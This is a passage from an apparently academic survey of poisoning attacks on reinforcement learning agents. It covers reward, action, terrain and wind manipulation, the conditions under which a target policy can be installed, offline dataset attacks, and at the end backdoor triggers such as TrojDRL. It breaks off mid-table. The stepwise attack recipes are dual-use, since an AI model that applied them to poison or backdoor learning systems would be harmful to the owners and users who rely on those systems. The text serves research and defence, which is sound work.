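A better experiment would change one of these at a time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained target policies on changed goals, such as running backwards. These targets are a good starting point because running backwards is roughly as complicated as running forwards but scores much worse. The study didn't compare them with random targets, so its results don't settle the question. The table sets out this comparison and three others.

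| Change | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Compare forward-running and backward-running HalfCheetah targets | If they are equally hard, the score matters little. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so episode length can't interfere. |
| Replace the original reward with 0, leaving only the penalty | Any remaining difference can't come from the value the victim gives up by obeying. |
| Start every episode from the same wide range of states and run it for a fixed number of steps | If the gap between random and expert shrinks, the visited states or the episode length caused part of it. |
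| Train a network directly on pairs of states and target actions, and count the examples it needs | This measures how hard each target is to imitate, without any reinforcement learning. |

The experimenter would need many targets of each grade, including random ones made in several ways, and should report the score of each. Constant policies would be useful controls, since they are equally simple but can differ in score. The experimenter should also try a range of penalty sizes for each target, because theory predicts that bad targets fail first as Δ shrinks, even if they are the easiest to learn when Δ is large. Measuring the mismatch at the end of training, with exploration switched off, would separate victims that learned the target slowly from those that never learned it.

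### Expert data is not an expert target

The words "medium" and "expert" have another meaning in offline reinforcement learning research, where they describe the agent that recorded the dataset. A "medium" dataset comes from one mediocre policy. A "medium-expert" dataset mixes data from a medium and an expert policy, and a "medium-replay" dataset contains everything a medium agent experienced during training, including its early failures. In their 2024 paper on fixed datasets, Xu and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on several of these datasets, so they measured how far the victim's performance fell, not how closely the victim matched a chosen policy.

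An offline attacker faces a learner that stays close to the behaviour in its data. Such learners are called pessimistic, because they avoid actions whose consequences the data doesn't show. Xu and colleagues assume that the victim finds nearly the best policy among those the dataset covers. Their policy contrast attack therefore looks for bad policies within the data and makes them appear good:

1. The attacker trains an agent on the dataset with the sign of every reward flipped. This yields a policy that is close to the worst one the data supports.
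2. The attacker trains a second agent on the true rewards to get a good policy, lowers the rewards for actions near that policy's, and trains again to find a different good policy. Five rounds give five good policies.
3. In the dataset for the victim, the attacker raises the reward of each recorded action that lies within a set radius of the bad policy's action. The bonus is largest for an exact match and falls in a straight line to 0 at the edge of the radius.
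4. The attacker gives a fixed low reward to recorded actions near those of any good policy. Where the good and bad policies agree, the action gets the bonus.

The sloping bonus comes from the adaptive target attack. Xu and colleagues found that the two halves of the method work better together than either does alone. If the attacker only promotes the bad policy, the victim may still settle on a good one, even when the bad policy has the highest total reward in the altered data.

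The next table shows the victims' final performance on D4RL's scale, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. TD3-BC, IQL and CQL are offline learning algorithms, and the attacker always used a different one from the victim. Every attack except the full inversion had the budget needed to flip the sign of 30% of the rewards. "Random policy promoted" adapts an earlier online attack that favours the actions of a randomly generated policy.

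| Dataset and victim | No attack | All rewards flipped | Policy contrast | 30% of rewards flipped | Random policy promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
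| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 |

Flipping every reward in the Walker2d medium dataset lowered the victim's score only from 81.8 to 67.7, because a single medium policy had recorded the data and there was little bad behaviour to copy. Doing the same to the medium-replay data brought the score down to about 0. The comparison isn't clean, since the victim used CQL in one case and IQL in the other. Any two rows of the table that share a task differ in both the dataset and the algorithm. The only test that held the dataset fixed used Hopper medium-expert, where the attack harmed all four algorithms that Xu and colleagues tried, though it harmed AWAC much less than the rest.

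The last column concerns random targets. Online, a victim can try any action the attacker favours, and random targets were the easiest to teach. Offline, promoting a random policy had no effect on Hopper medium-replay and little on HalfCheetah medium-expert, but it almost destroyed performance on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Xu and colleagues attribute the generally weaker results to the possibility that an arbitrary policy may lie outside the data, where a pessimistic learner won't follow it. If so, the difficulty of an offline target depends on whether the dataset already contains similar behaviour, and an expert target could be easier than a random one if the data came from an expert.

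## When can a target policy not be installed?

An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can teach any policy to a learner that stores a separate value for each state and action. The attacker can't install every policy if the learner's estimates for different actions depend on each other, or if rewards must stay within a fixed range. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identified which target policies an attacker can install with little total change to the rewards in a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP), where a list of numbers, called features, describes each pair of state and action.

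### What "attackable" means

Each action a in state s has a list of n features, φ(s, a). In a linear MDP, the expected reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is a list of n weights. The probability of each next state is also a weighted sum of the features. The Q-values are therefore weighted sums of the features too, so the learner only has to estimate n weights for each step.

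Training lasts for T episodes of H steps each. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret per episode shrinks to zero as T grows. A linear MDP is attackable for a given target policy if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost C that grows more slowly than T. For example, if C grows like √T, training four times as long only doubles the cost.

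Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust if it is not attackable. This definition concerns how much tampering an attack requires, so an attacker who can keep altering rewards at the same rate forever may still succeed.

### The test

The attacker looks for poisoned weights θ′ₕ to replace the true weights θₕ. Let Q′ be the Q-values that result. The test finds the largest gap g that satisfies these constraints:

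1. Q′ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′ₕ(s, a) + g for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √n

The first two apply at every step h, in every state s that the target policy can reach at that step. The environment is attackable if the largest g is positive, and robust if it is zero or negative.

The first constraint makes the target action better than every other action by at least g. The second leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker doesn't alter any rewards while the victim follows the target policy. The third keeps the poisoned weights on the same scale as ordinary ones. With finitely many states and actions, standard software can solve the problem.

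If g is positive, the attacker uses the poisoned weights to calculate the reward whenever the victim departs from the target policy. The victim then learns in a consistent environment where the target policy is best and each departure adds at least g to its regret. If g is 0.1 and the victim's regret over 1,000,000 episodes is 1,000, it can depart from the target at most 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 times, and the attacker changes the reward only on those departures.

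An environment is robust if at least one no-regret learner resists every attack that changes only a small share of the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. If such an attack worked, this learner would take target actions almost all the time, and nearly all the rewards it received for them would be genuine. Its estimates for target actions would therefore be nearly correct, and its estimates for other actions would be no higher. But these estimates would give a solution to the test with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible if the largest g is negative. The proof needs stronger regularisation than the usual LSVI-UCB, but no special defence against poisoning.

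### A target that is always average

Suppose a task lasts one step and has three actions. The first two have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third, the target, has (½, ½). Whatever weights the attacker chooses, the target's reward is the average of the other two. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so the target can never be strictly best. The largest possible g is 0, which occurs when all three rewards are equal.

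A learner could ignore the target action and still have no regret, because one of the other actions is always at least as good. No attack would make that learner choose the target. A different learner might choose the target when all three rewards are equal, depending on how it breaks ties. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) excludes a gap of zero from its test.

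Small changes to the features can change whether a target policy can be installed. In the table, the target's true reward is 0.6, which the attack cannot change.

| Target's features | Sum of the other two rewards | Lowest possible reward for the better one | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| a third feature of its own | any | 0 or lower | at least 0.6 |

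In the last row, the actions have features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The attacker can now lower the first two rewards without affecting the third, which removes the obstacle to installing the target policy.

MountainCar could present the same obstacle. If a victim's Q-values were a linear function of the car's acceleration (−1, 0 or 1), the Q-value of coasting would always be the average of the other two, so an attacker could never make coasting the best action. A DQN agent has a separate output for each action, so it can rank coasting first. A learner that also used the square of the acceleration as a feature could too, by giving that feature a negative weight.

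### Separate actions and shared features

The idea of testing the environment instead of the learner comes from work on bandits, which are one-step tasks with no states. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with three actions whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The target is the first action, with a true reward of 1. The other two actions' features add up to (0, 4), four times the target's, so their rewards must add up to 4, and at least one must be 2 or more, which is more than the target's 1. If the third action is removed, the attacker can use weights of (−2, 1), which keep the target's reward at 1 and lower the second action's from 3 to 0. Adding actions can therefore protect a learner if the actions share features.

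Wang and colleagues also show that an attacker can always install the target when every action has its own feature. In their proof, the attacker lowers the other rewards as far as necessary, although the limit on the size of the weights would sometimes prevent this.

Whether a target policy can be installed depends on how the learner represents its actions, not on whether there are finitely many of them. A recommender system chooses from a finite list, but if it scores items with a linear function of their embeddings, an item whose embedding lies between those of other items can never score strictly higher than all of them. A TD3 agent has continuous actions, but its critic is a neural network and can assign the highest Q-value to a torque in the middle of the range. The adaptive target attack depends on this ability because its penalty makes the reward peak at the target action. A linear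 representation can rule out such a peak, whatever action distance the attacker uses.

Even when a learner has separate outputs for each action, a target policy may be impossible to install because the learner shares features between states. Suppose an agent has separate weights for left and right, and the features of state 3 are the average of those of states 1 and 2. If it prefers left in states 1 and 2, it must also prefer left in state 3. An attacker can't teach it to go right only in state 3 unless its features change. Deep networks change their features during training, so this argument strictly applies only to learners with fixed features.

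A target can also be impossible to install when actions share parts. Balasubramanian and colleagues study learners that choose a combination of items, such as the links in a route through a network. Each link has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner looks for the cheapest route. The attacker's best option is to make every link outside the target route cost 1. Suppose three links of the target route cost 2.4 in total, and a two-link detour bypasses them. The detour costs at most 2, so the learner will always prefer it, and the attacker cannot install the target route.

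They tested this on a 1,892-node network from the photo-sharing site Flickr. When they chose target routes that failed the test, the attack's cost grew in proportion to time and the learner rarely took the target route. With randomly generated targets, the cost grew more slowly than time and the learner took the target route regularly.

An attacker who can't install the exact target policy may still be able to install one close to it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to allow a set of acceptable actions in each state, as long as all the resulting policies visit the same states.

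### When the attacker has to learn the environment

The test uses the target's true reward, which a black-box attacker doesn't know. In Wang and colleagues' method, the attacker first gives false rewards that make the target look best. The victim then chooses the target often, and the attacker records its true rewards before running the test and beginning the real attack. The attack cost grows roughly like T^(3/4) against LinUCB, a standard learner for linear bandits, and roughly like T^(4/5), still slower than T, against an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards.

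Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues adapt this two-stage approach to linear MDPs and again get a cost of about T^(3/4). Their proof assumes, among other things, that the first stage succeeds and that the attacker's data cover the relevant features well. If the black-box version fails its test, other attacks may still work on the environment.

An attacker's lack of knowledge can also be a barrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an environment in which an informed attacker needs little corrupted data but an uninformed one needs a great deal. Only one of many possible targets works, and the uninformed attacker has to find it by steering the learner through them in turn. Each switch requires far more corrupted data than the last, so the total grows exponentially with the number of targets.

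### When rewards must stay within a range

Even with a separate feature for every state and action, an attacker can fail if rewards have a lower limit. Rangi, Xu and colleagues prove this in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with an example in which each episode has two steps, rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the target policy always takes action 1.

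| State | Action 1 (target) | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | reward 0.25, stay in A | reward 1, move to B |
| B | reward 0.6, stay in B | reward 1, move to A |

A victim that starts in A and follows the target policy gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead takes action 2 and then action 1, it gets at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, because the attacker can't lower the first reward below 0 and can't change the second. The target policy therefore can't be optimal.

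Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe this as a special case of their test, with a gap of −0.1. That figure requires replacing the third constraint with the rule that rewards stay between 0 and 1. Under the constraint as written, the attacker could give action 2 in state A a reward of −1, and the attack would succeed.

Changing only the executed actions doesn't work here either. Suppose the victim chooses action 2 in state A. If the attacker leaves that action unchanged, the victim gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 over the episode. If the attacker replaces it with action 1, the victim gets 0.5, which only equals what it would get by following the target policy.

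Rangi and colleagues show that changing both actions and rewards always works if every target action has a positive expected reward. Whenever the victim departs from the target, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, a victim that disobeys on the first step now gets 0 + 0.25, because it reaches the same state as if it had obeyed but loses that step's reward. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment. For learners whose regret grows like √T, the number of changes also grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No attack can improve on the √T rate against all such learners, because at least one of them tolerates any total corruption that grows more slowly than √T.

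If rewards are unbounded, an attacker can install the target policy by changing rewards alone, and the total manipulation again grows roughly like √T. Rangi and colleagues' attacker estimates the average rewards but not the transitions. It therefore makes the penalty for deviating from the target policy large enough to work even if deviating led to the highest plausible rewards for the rest of the episode and following it led to the lowest.

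### Experiments on vulnerable and robust versions of the same task

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their predictions on continuous versions of MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum upright, and on FrozenLake, which has discrete moves on an 8 × 8 grid. To get linear versions of these tasks, they used CTRL, which trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. CTRL produces different features on each run. By stopping it early and repeating it, they collected some versions of each task that the test classed as vulnerable and others that it classed as robust.

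The victims were LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB, which uses CTRL to learn features. The target policies included running backwards and climbing the wrong hill. In the first experiment, each attack lasted up to 20,000 episodes, with 20 trials for each class. The researchers tracked the total change to the rewards so far (the cumulative perturbation) and the distance between the network weights of the victim's policy and the target policy (the policy difference).

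In vulnerable versions, the policy difference fell quickly towards zero and the cumulative perturbation levelled off. In robust versions, the policy difference stayed large and erratic, and the cumulative perturbation kept rising at least linearly. The distance between weights is a crude measure of policy difference, since two networks with very different weights can behave alike.

A second experiment therefore checked behaviour directly, using 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task. For example, HalfCheetah had to move backwards on average, and the pendulum had to stay within 5 degrees of horizontal. To judge whether the cumulative perturbation grew more slowly over time, the researchers fitted a straight line to its early part and checked whether the rest fell mostly below that line. The table shows how often the result matched the prediction.

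| Task | Vulnerable: cost slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: cost did not slow | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but the measures used to test them are lenient. A cost whose growth rate fell to half its early value and then stayed there would count as slowing, even though the cost would still grow in proportion to time. In FrozenLake, the attack counted as successful if the agent failed to reach its original goal, but an agent that had learned nothing would also fail to reach it.

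Stopping CTRL early could also have affected the results. If it left the victim with poor features, the victim might have struggled to learn any skilled policy, and the attack would then have failed for reasons unrelated to the test. Training the same victim on the rewards that originally produced the target policy would show whether it could learn that behaviour.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantee covers the learned linear model and may not hold for the original task. The same task could be classed as vulnerable or robust depending on the CTRL run, so the label applies to a set of features rather than to HalfCheetah or MountainCar itself. An owner can't conclude from a "robust" label that a different learner would be safe on the same task.

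The label also depends on how accurately the attacker or owner knows the features. In randomly generated linear MDPs with 20 states and five actions, the researchers added noise to the reward weights and checked whether the test gave the same result. At the highest noise level, the result stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where the gap was clearly positive or negative, but in only 60% of cases where the gap was within 0.1 of zero. Noise in the transitions never changed the result, while even a little noise in the features often did.

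## What if the attacker changes actions or dynamics instead of rewards?

An attacker who can't alter the rewards may still be able to intercept the victim's commands. In action poisoning, the attacker replaces the victim's chosen action with another, and the victim attributes the result to its own choice. Liu and Lai give the example of changing the brake force in a self-driving car. Every reward is genuine, so the attack never produces an impossible value like the −4 that reward poisoning can leave in MountainCar. However, the attacker can only punish the victim with outcomes that some available action already leads to.

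### Three actions worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2

Suppose a task lasts one step and has three actions: A gives a reward of 1.0, B gives 0.6 and C gives 0.2. The table shows what the victim earns for each choice, with and without an attack.

| Victim chooses | No attack | To teach B | To teach C, leaving C alone | To teach C by swapping A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 (C executed) | 0.2 (C executed) | 0.2 (C executed) |
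| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 (C executed) | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 (A executed) |

To teach B, the attacker executes C whenever the victim chooses A. Once the victim has learned to choose B, the attacker no longer needs to intervene. Substituting a worse action can't teach C, because no action is worse than C, and the best the attacker can achieve is a three-way tie. Swapping A and C makes C look best, but the attacker then has to intervene almost every time the victim acts. The victim also keeps earning 1.0 until the attacker stops, so its preference for C does no harm until then. An attacker who could change rewards could teach C with any penalty above 0.8 on A and B.

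Liu and Lai therefore allow only target policies where every state has at least one action with a lower Q-value than the target action, assuming that the victim follows the target policy afterwards. With two actions, as in CartPole, the target action must then be the better one in every state, which makes the target policy optimal. So an attacker who doesn't change target actions can only teach a CartPole victim an optimal policy, which it would have learned without the attack.

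Having more actions gives the attacker more options, but a random target policy is still likely to fail. Liu and Lai's simulation has ten states and five actions. A target drawn at random from all five actions would avoid the worst action in all ten states at most 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so they removed each state's worst action before drawing.

A more skilled target policy therefore helps the attacker here, whereas random targets were the easiest to teach in Xu and Singh's reward-poisoning experiments. A larger lead over the worst action makes the target easier to learn, and in the example A leads by 0.8 and B by 0.4. But a high overall score doesn't guarantee that a policy meets the condition, because even an optimal policy fails it if all actions are equally good in some state.

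### Finding the worst action in a finite list

An attacker who knew the environment could execute the worst action every time the victim disobeyed. Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, has to find the worst action while the victim trains. It follows three rules, where H is the number of steps in an episode:

1. If the victim chooses the target action, leave it alone.
2. If it chooses any other action, execute the target action with probability 1 − 1/H.
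3. Otherwise, execute the non-target action that currently looks worst.

The second rule lets the attacker collect data, although it seems lenient. To evaluate an action, the attacker has to see what happens when the victim takes it once and then follows the target policy. An untrained victim won't follow that policy, so the attacker substitutes the target actions. With H = 10, the environment carries out nine target actions in a row at least 39% of the time (0.9⁹), whatever the victim does. LCB-H ignores the later rewards when the actions depart from the target policy and gives extra weight to the cases where they don't.

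LCB-H picks the worst-looking action by subtracting an uncertainty margin from each action's estimate and taking the lowest result. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the attacker tries unfamiliar actions first and later settles on the worst one.

The leniency also gives the agent less incentive to learn the target action. Suppose the agent can choose A, B or C at the last step of a ten-step episode, and the target is B. Choosing A then earns 0.56 on average (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2), only 0.04 less than choosing B.

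Liu and Lai measure cost by the number of actions the attacker replaces. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

replaced actions ≤ deviations ≤ H(Reg + 2H²√(Reg · log(1/p)))/g + 307SAH⁴ log(2SAT/p)/g²

Deviations are the steps on which the victim chooses a non-target action. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and g is the smallest margin between a target action and the worst action in the same state. Reg is an upper bound on the victim's regret, measured against the best policy for each episode because the attacker's substitutions change over time. The first term comes from the victim's learning and the second from the attacker's search. As with reward poisoning, the mismatch shrinks towards zero if Reg grows more slowly than T.

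The bound describes long-run growth and is far too loose to predict the cost of a real attack. In the simulation, the victim moves around a ring of ten cells, by up to two cells at a time, for a billion ten-step episodes. The average rewards lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so g is at most 0.6. The second term alone exceeds 12 billion, more than the 10 billion steps in the simulation. The measured cost was much lower, and against three learners it grew only with the logarithm of training time. LCB-H did nearly as well as a version that knew the environment.

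### Why continuous actions need a radius and a partition

LCB-H can't handle continuous actions. The agent's action would almost never match the target exactly, so the attacker would have to intervene on practically every step. The attacker would also need a separate estimate for each of infinitely many actions.

Luo and colleagues use their tolerance radius to avoid the constant intervention. Their attack, LCBT, limits the number of estimates by dividing the action range into pieces and testing one representative action from each. It splits the whole range in half, then splits the halves, and so on. To choose a replacement action, the attacker repeatedly moves to the half with the lower estimated bound until it reaches an undivided piece. It splits that piece once it has enough data that the piece's width is the main source of uncertainty. The pieces therefore become small near the worst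 action and stay large elsewhere.

This works only if similar actions have similar values, which Luo and colleagues assume. They also divide the states into regions: 16 for a slider on a rail, 81 for a vehicle on a plane, and 59,049 for a five-dimensional version of the vehicle task. The last two figures correspond to nine intervals per dimension, so the number of regions grows exponentially as dimensions are added.

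The cost bound has the form

Reg + MH³K^E log(MT)

apart from constant factors, where M is the number of state regions and K is the number of episodes. With the settings in their experiments, E is 1/3 for one-number actions, 1/2 for two and 5/7 for five. If training lasts 1,000 times as long, the factor K^E becomes 10 times as large in the slider task and about 139 times as large in the five-dimensional task. With a finite list, the matching term grows only logarithmically.

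Luo and colleagues tested the trained victims on states that the target policy visits, and counted how often the victims' actions fell within the radius. The slider normally earns more by moving further, but the target policy keeps it in the middle of the rail. The vehicle normally earns more near a central point, but the target policy keeps it at least one unit away. The ranges in the table cover two training lengths.

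| Task | Numbers per action | Victim | Attacker knows the environment | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 1 | DDPG | 99.8–99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider | 1 | PPO | 98.6% | 98.6–99.5% |
| Vehicle | 2 | DDPG | 77.5–83.6% | 70.7–72.7% |
| Vehicle | 2 | TD3 | 99.6–99.9% | 98.6–99.1% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | 5 | DDPG | 82.5–88.1% | 52.8–64.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | 5 | TD3 | 95.9–98.3% | 97.0–97.4% |

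Luo and colleagues highlight similarity above 98% for PPO and TD3, but PPO faced only the slider, and TD3 fell slightly short of 98% in five dimensions. DDPG did much worse on both vehicle tasks. On the plane, it also did badly when the attacker knew the environment, so the search for the worst action can't be the main problem there. The search seems to matter more in five dimensions. But a random action would fall within the radius only about 0.5% of the time there, so a score of 53% still shows that the attack had a strong influence.

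As in Xu and Singh's neighbourhood attack, a victim outside the radius gets no information about which way to move. In the five-dimensional task, Luo and colleagues therefore started the attack only after 50 episodes with DDPG and 100 with TD3, so that the victim could come across the target region while the values of neighbouring actions still varied smoothly.

They also warn that low-value targets raise the attack cost, as the three-action example suggests. In both tasks, the target is the best policy that satisfies a restriction, so the experiments don't test a truly bad target.

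### Changing where actions lead

An attacker can also change the consequences of the victim's actions rather than the actions themselves. Rakhsha and colleagues make the actions the attacker doesn't want less valuable by having them lead to worse states. If the attacker shifts probability q from a next state with value V₁ to one with a lower value V₂, the action's Q-value falls by γq(V₁ − V₂). How far the attacker can lower the Q-value therefore depends on how bad the worst state is. Changing the transitions has little effect if all states have similar values, and no effect in a one-step task like the three-action example.

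In Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain, the target policy is to go right in every state. Changing only the transitions became impossible once the target policy had to outscore every other policy by more than 0.75. Changing both rewards and transitions could cost much less than changing either alone. They set the cost of changing a reward by 1 at three times the cost of changing a probability by 1. Moving probability from one next state to another changes two entries, since one state loses what the other gains. With γ = 0.99, moving probability costs less than changing the reward for the same effect when the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67.

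Rakhsha and colleagues leave target actions untouched when the victim learns online, as they do in their reward attack. This also makes the combined attack easier to compute. For a chain with 100 states, the calculation took 1.3 seconds instead of 273. They measured success by the 0/1 mismatch.

### Attacks through terrain and wind

Someone who supplies the victim's simulator could edit the transition probabilities directly and also plant hidden triggers. An outside attacker is more likely to control something physical, such as a slope. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot crossing a grid of cells at different heights. (The lead author, Hang Xu, is not the Xu of the adaptive target attack.) The robot can move in four directions and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its destination. Its chance of completing a move depends on the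 difference in height between the two cells. The attacker changes the heights so that the robot learns to take a different path.

Their attack, TEPA, is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At regular intervals, it observes the victim's policy and adjusts the terrain. It tries to minimize the difference between the current situation, with the altered terrain and the victim's current policy, and an ideal one, with the original terrain and the target policy. The measure is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

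D(p‖q) = sum of p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

Here p gives the current probabilities and q the ideal ones. Suppose the ideal is to go right 90% of the time and left 10%. A victim that goes each way half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that goes right 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04. TEPA averages these divergences over states and actions, and includes the probabilities of the next states so that changes to the terrain count too. The divergence is infinite if the victim ever takes an action that has probability 0 in the ideal, so a deterministic target policy must be adjusted to give every action some probability before the formula is usable.

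By the end of training, victims took the target action in 95% of target states. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward poisoning reached 85% with its fast state-by-state method and 40% without it. Changes in height and changes in reward have no common scale, so these figures don't show that altering terrain is the better attack. The terrain changes could also be drastic. In a second task, where the attacker redirected the robot to another goal, one alteration added 0.79 to the probability that a move would fail and leave the robot in place.

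TEPA also worked on learners it hadn't trained against. Hang Xu and colleagues trained a version on each of three simple learners and used it to attack the other two. Each version exceeded 80% success within 3,000 steps. The version trained on Q-learning transferred best, perhaps because that learner explored the most.

TEPA's attacker still has to know how heights affect movement. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed this requirement. Their attacker sees only the victim's states and actions, and trains a neural network to summarize each sequence of them as a list of numbers. The network learns summaries from which it can predict the victim's next action and the environment's response. The attacker then compares the victim's summary z with the target's summary z* and tries to minimize

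(1 − ω)(1 − cosine similarity of z and z*) + ω × (size of the change to the environment)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The weight ω sets how strongly the attacker prioritizes small changes. On the grid, raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the total change in height by about a quarter, from 21.6 to 16.1. But an attacker with ω = 0.5 needed 800 episodes to learn its strategy, while one with ω = 0.1 needed 300.

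Hang Xu and colleagues also attacked victims learning LunarLander by changing the strength and direction of the wind. The attacker wanted the victim to hover near a flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. It adjusted the wind every 80 episodes, and an attack succeeded when the victim's similarity to the target behavior exceeded 90%. A DQN victim reached this level within two adjustments and a PPO victim within three. A victim that used a basic policy-gradient method and updated its policy less often took ten. They report that the DQN and PPO victims still hovered after the original conditions returned.

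The similarity score compares summaries from the attacker's own network, which may leave out differences that matter, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the victim takes the target action 90% of the time. The attacker also needs an example of the target behaviour, which the researchers produced by training an agent with modified rewards. Only the states in LunarLander are continuous, although the researchers call it a continuous environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack works on continuous actions such as torques. Nothing in the similarity formula rules them out.

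### Targets that work against the victim's own goals

Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, say that these earlier targets were optimal or nearly optimal for the victim's own task, and that the victim failed to adopt them only because of the environment's dynamics. This description fits the grid paths better than the lander that never lands. They chose a path three times as long as the shortest one. Each step reduces the victim's reward by 1, so this target conflicts with the victim's goal as well as the terrain.

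KL divergence is a poor guide for this harder problem. It combines the victim's behaviour and the changes to the terrain in one number, so an accurate attack with moderate changes can get the same score as a less accurate one with small changes. Bector and colleagues reward the attacker only for accuracy and control the size of the changes through its discount factor. When the current situation is far from the ideal one, the discount factor is high and the attacker plans far ahead. As the difference shrinks, the discount factor falls and the attacker concentrates on changes that bring reward soon.

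They tried both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance to measure this difference. Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the probability moved times the distance it moves. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, moving a probability of 0.1 to the next cell counts as 0.1, and moving it five cells counts as 0.5. KL divergence ignores how far apart the outcomes are, much as the 0/1 distance ignores how far apart two actions are.

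Bector and colleagues scored the victim on accuracy and soft accuracy. Accuracy is the share of target states in which the target action is the victim's most probable one, and soft accuracy is the average probability of the target action. If the victim chooses the target direction 30% of the time and each of the other three about 23% of the time in every target state, its accuracy is 100% but its soft accuracy is 30%.

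During training, the best constant discount factor (0.90) gave higher accuracy than the variable ones. But when the attacker faced victims with new random starting values, the version based on Wasserstein distance was the most accurate and changed the terrain the least. TEPA stopped improving after about 11,000 training episodes and still hadn't improved after about 20,000. The comparison with TEPA uses only one training run per method because TEPA took so long to train. Accuracy was also measured on the altered terrain, where the long path may be the victim's best option, so the scores don't show whether the victim would keep taking that path if the terrain returned to normal.

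The method needs finite sets of states and actions, because the attacker records the victim's latest action in every state. Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey describes two extensions to multiple learners. In one, the attacker changes a shared environment to steer a group of agents towards the same behaviour. The other targets federated reinforcement learning, in which several agents train separately and combine what they learn. According to the survey, a few malicious agents can corrupt the shared policy by poisoning their own local environments.

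Some agents learn a model of the environment and use it to plan, and an attacker can target this model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts the data the agent learns its model from, without changing the real environment. Small errors in the model can add up over a long plan. For example, if each predicted step has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 20-step plan has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

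## Do hidden-trigger attacks carry over between discrete and continuous actions?

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the victim to take the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise to perform as well as an unattacked agent. An owner would soon notice a victim that misbehaved all the time. Researchers measure the first aim by the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered states in which the victim takes the target action, and the second by the *benign return*, the victim's total reward per episode when the trigger is absent. An attack must do well on both measures to be useful.

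Most of these attacks link each trigger to a single target action, such as "brake". A constant action is easy to learn, but it is hard to make the victim choose it even where it is a very bad action, without disrupting the rest of the training.

### Three attacks for discrete actions

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents learning six Atari games. They stamped a small patch in the corner of occasional frames and replaced the reward on those steps with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it didn't. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor. Without the patch, the agents played as well as normal ones. With the patch on every frame, the Breakout agents lost a life after about 25 frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal agent.

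Fixed rewards work only if they outweigh the later reward the victim gives up. Suppose docking in the two-cell corridor earns a reward of 100, and the attacker wants a trigger in cell 1 to make the robot go left into the wall. With γ = 0.9, cell 1 is normally worth 90 and cell 2 is worth 100. The table shows the total reward the robot expects from each action under fixed rewards and under the adjusted rewards of SleeperNets, a later attack.

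| Action in cell 1, trigger present | Fixed reward | Total | Adjusted reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
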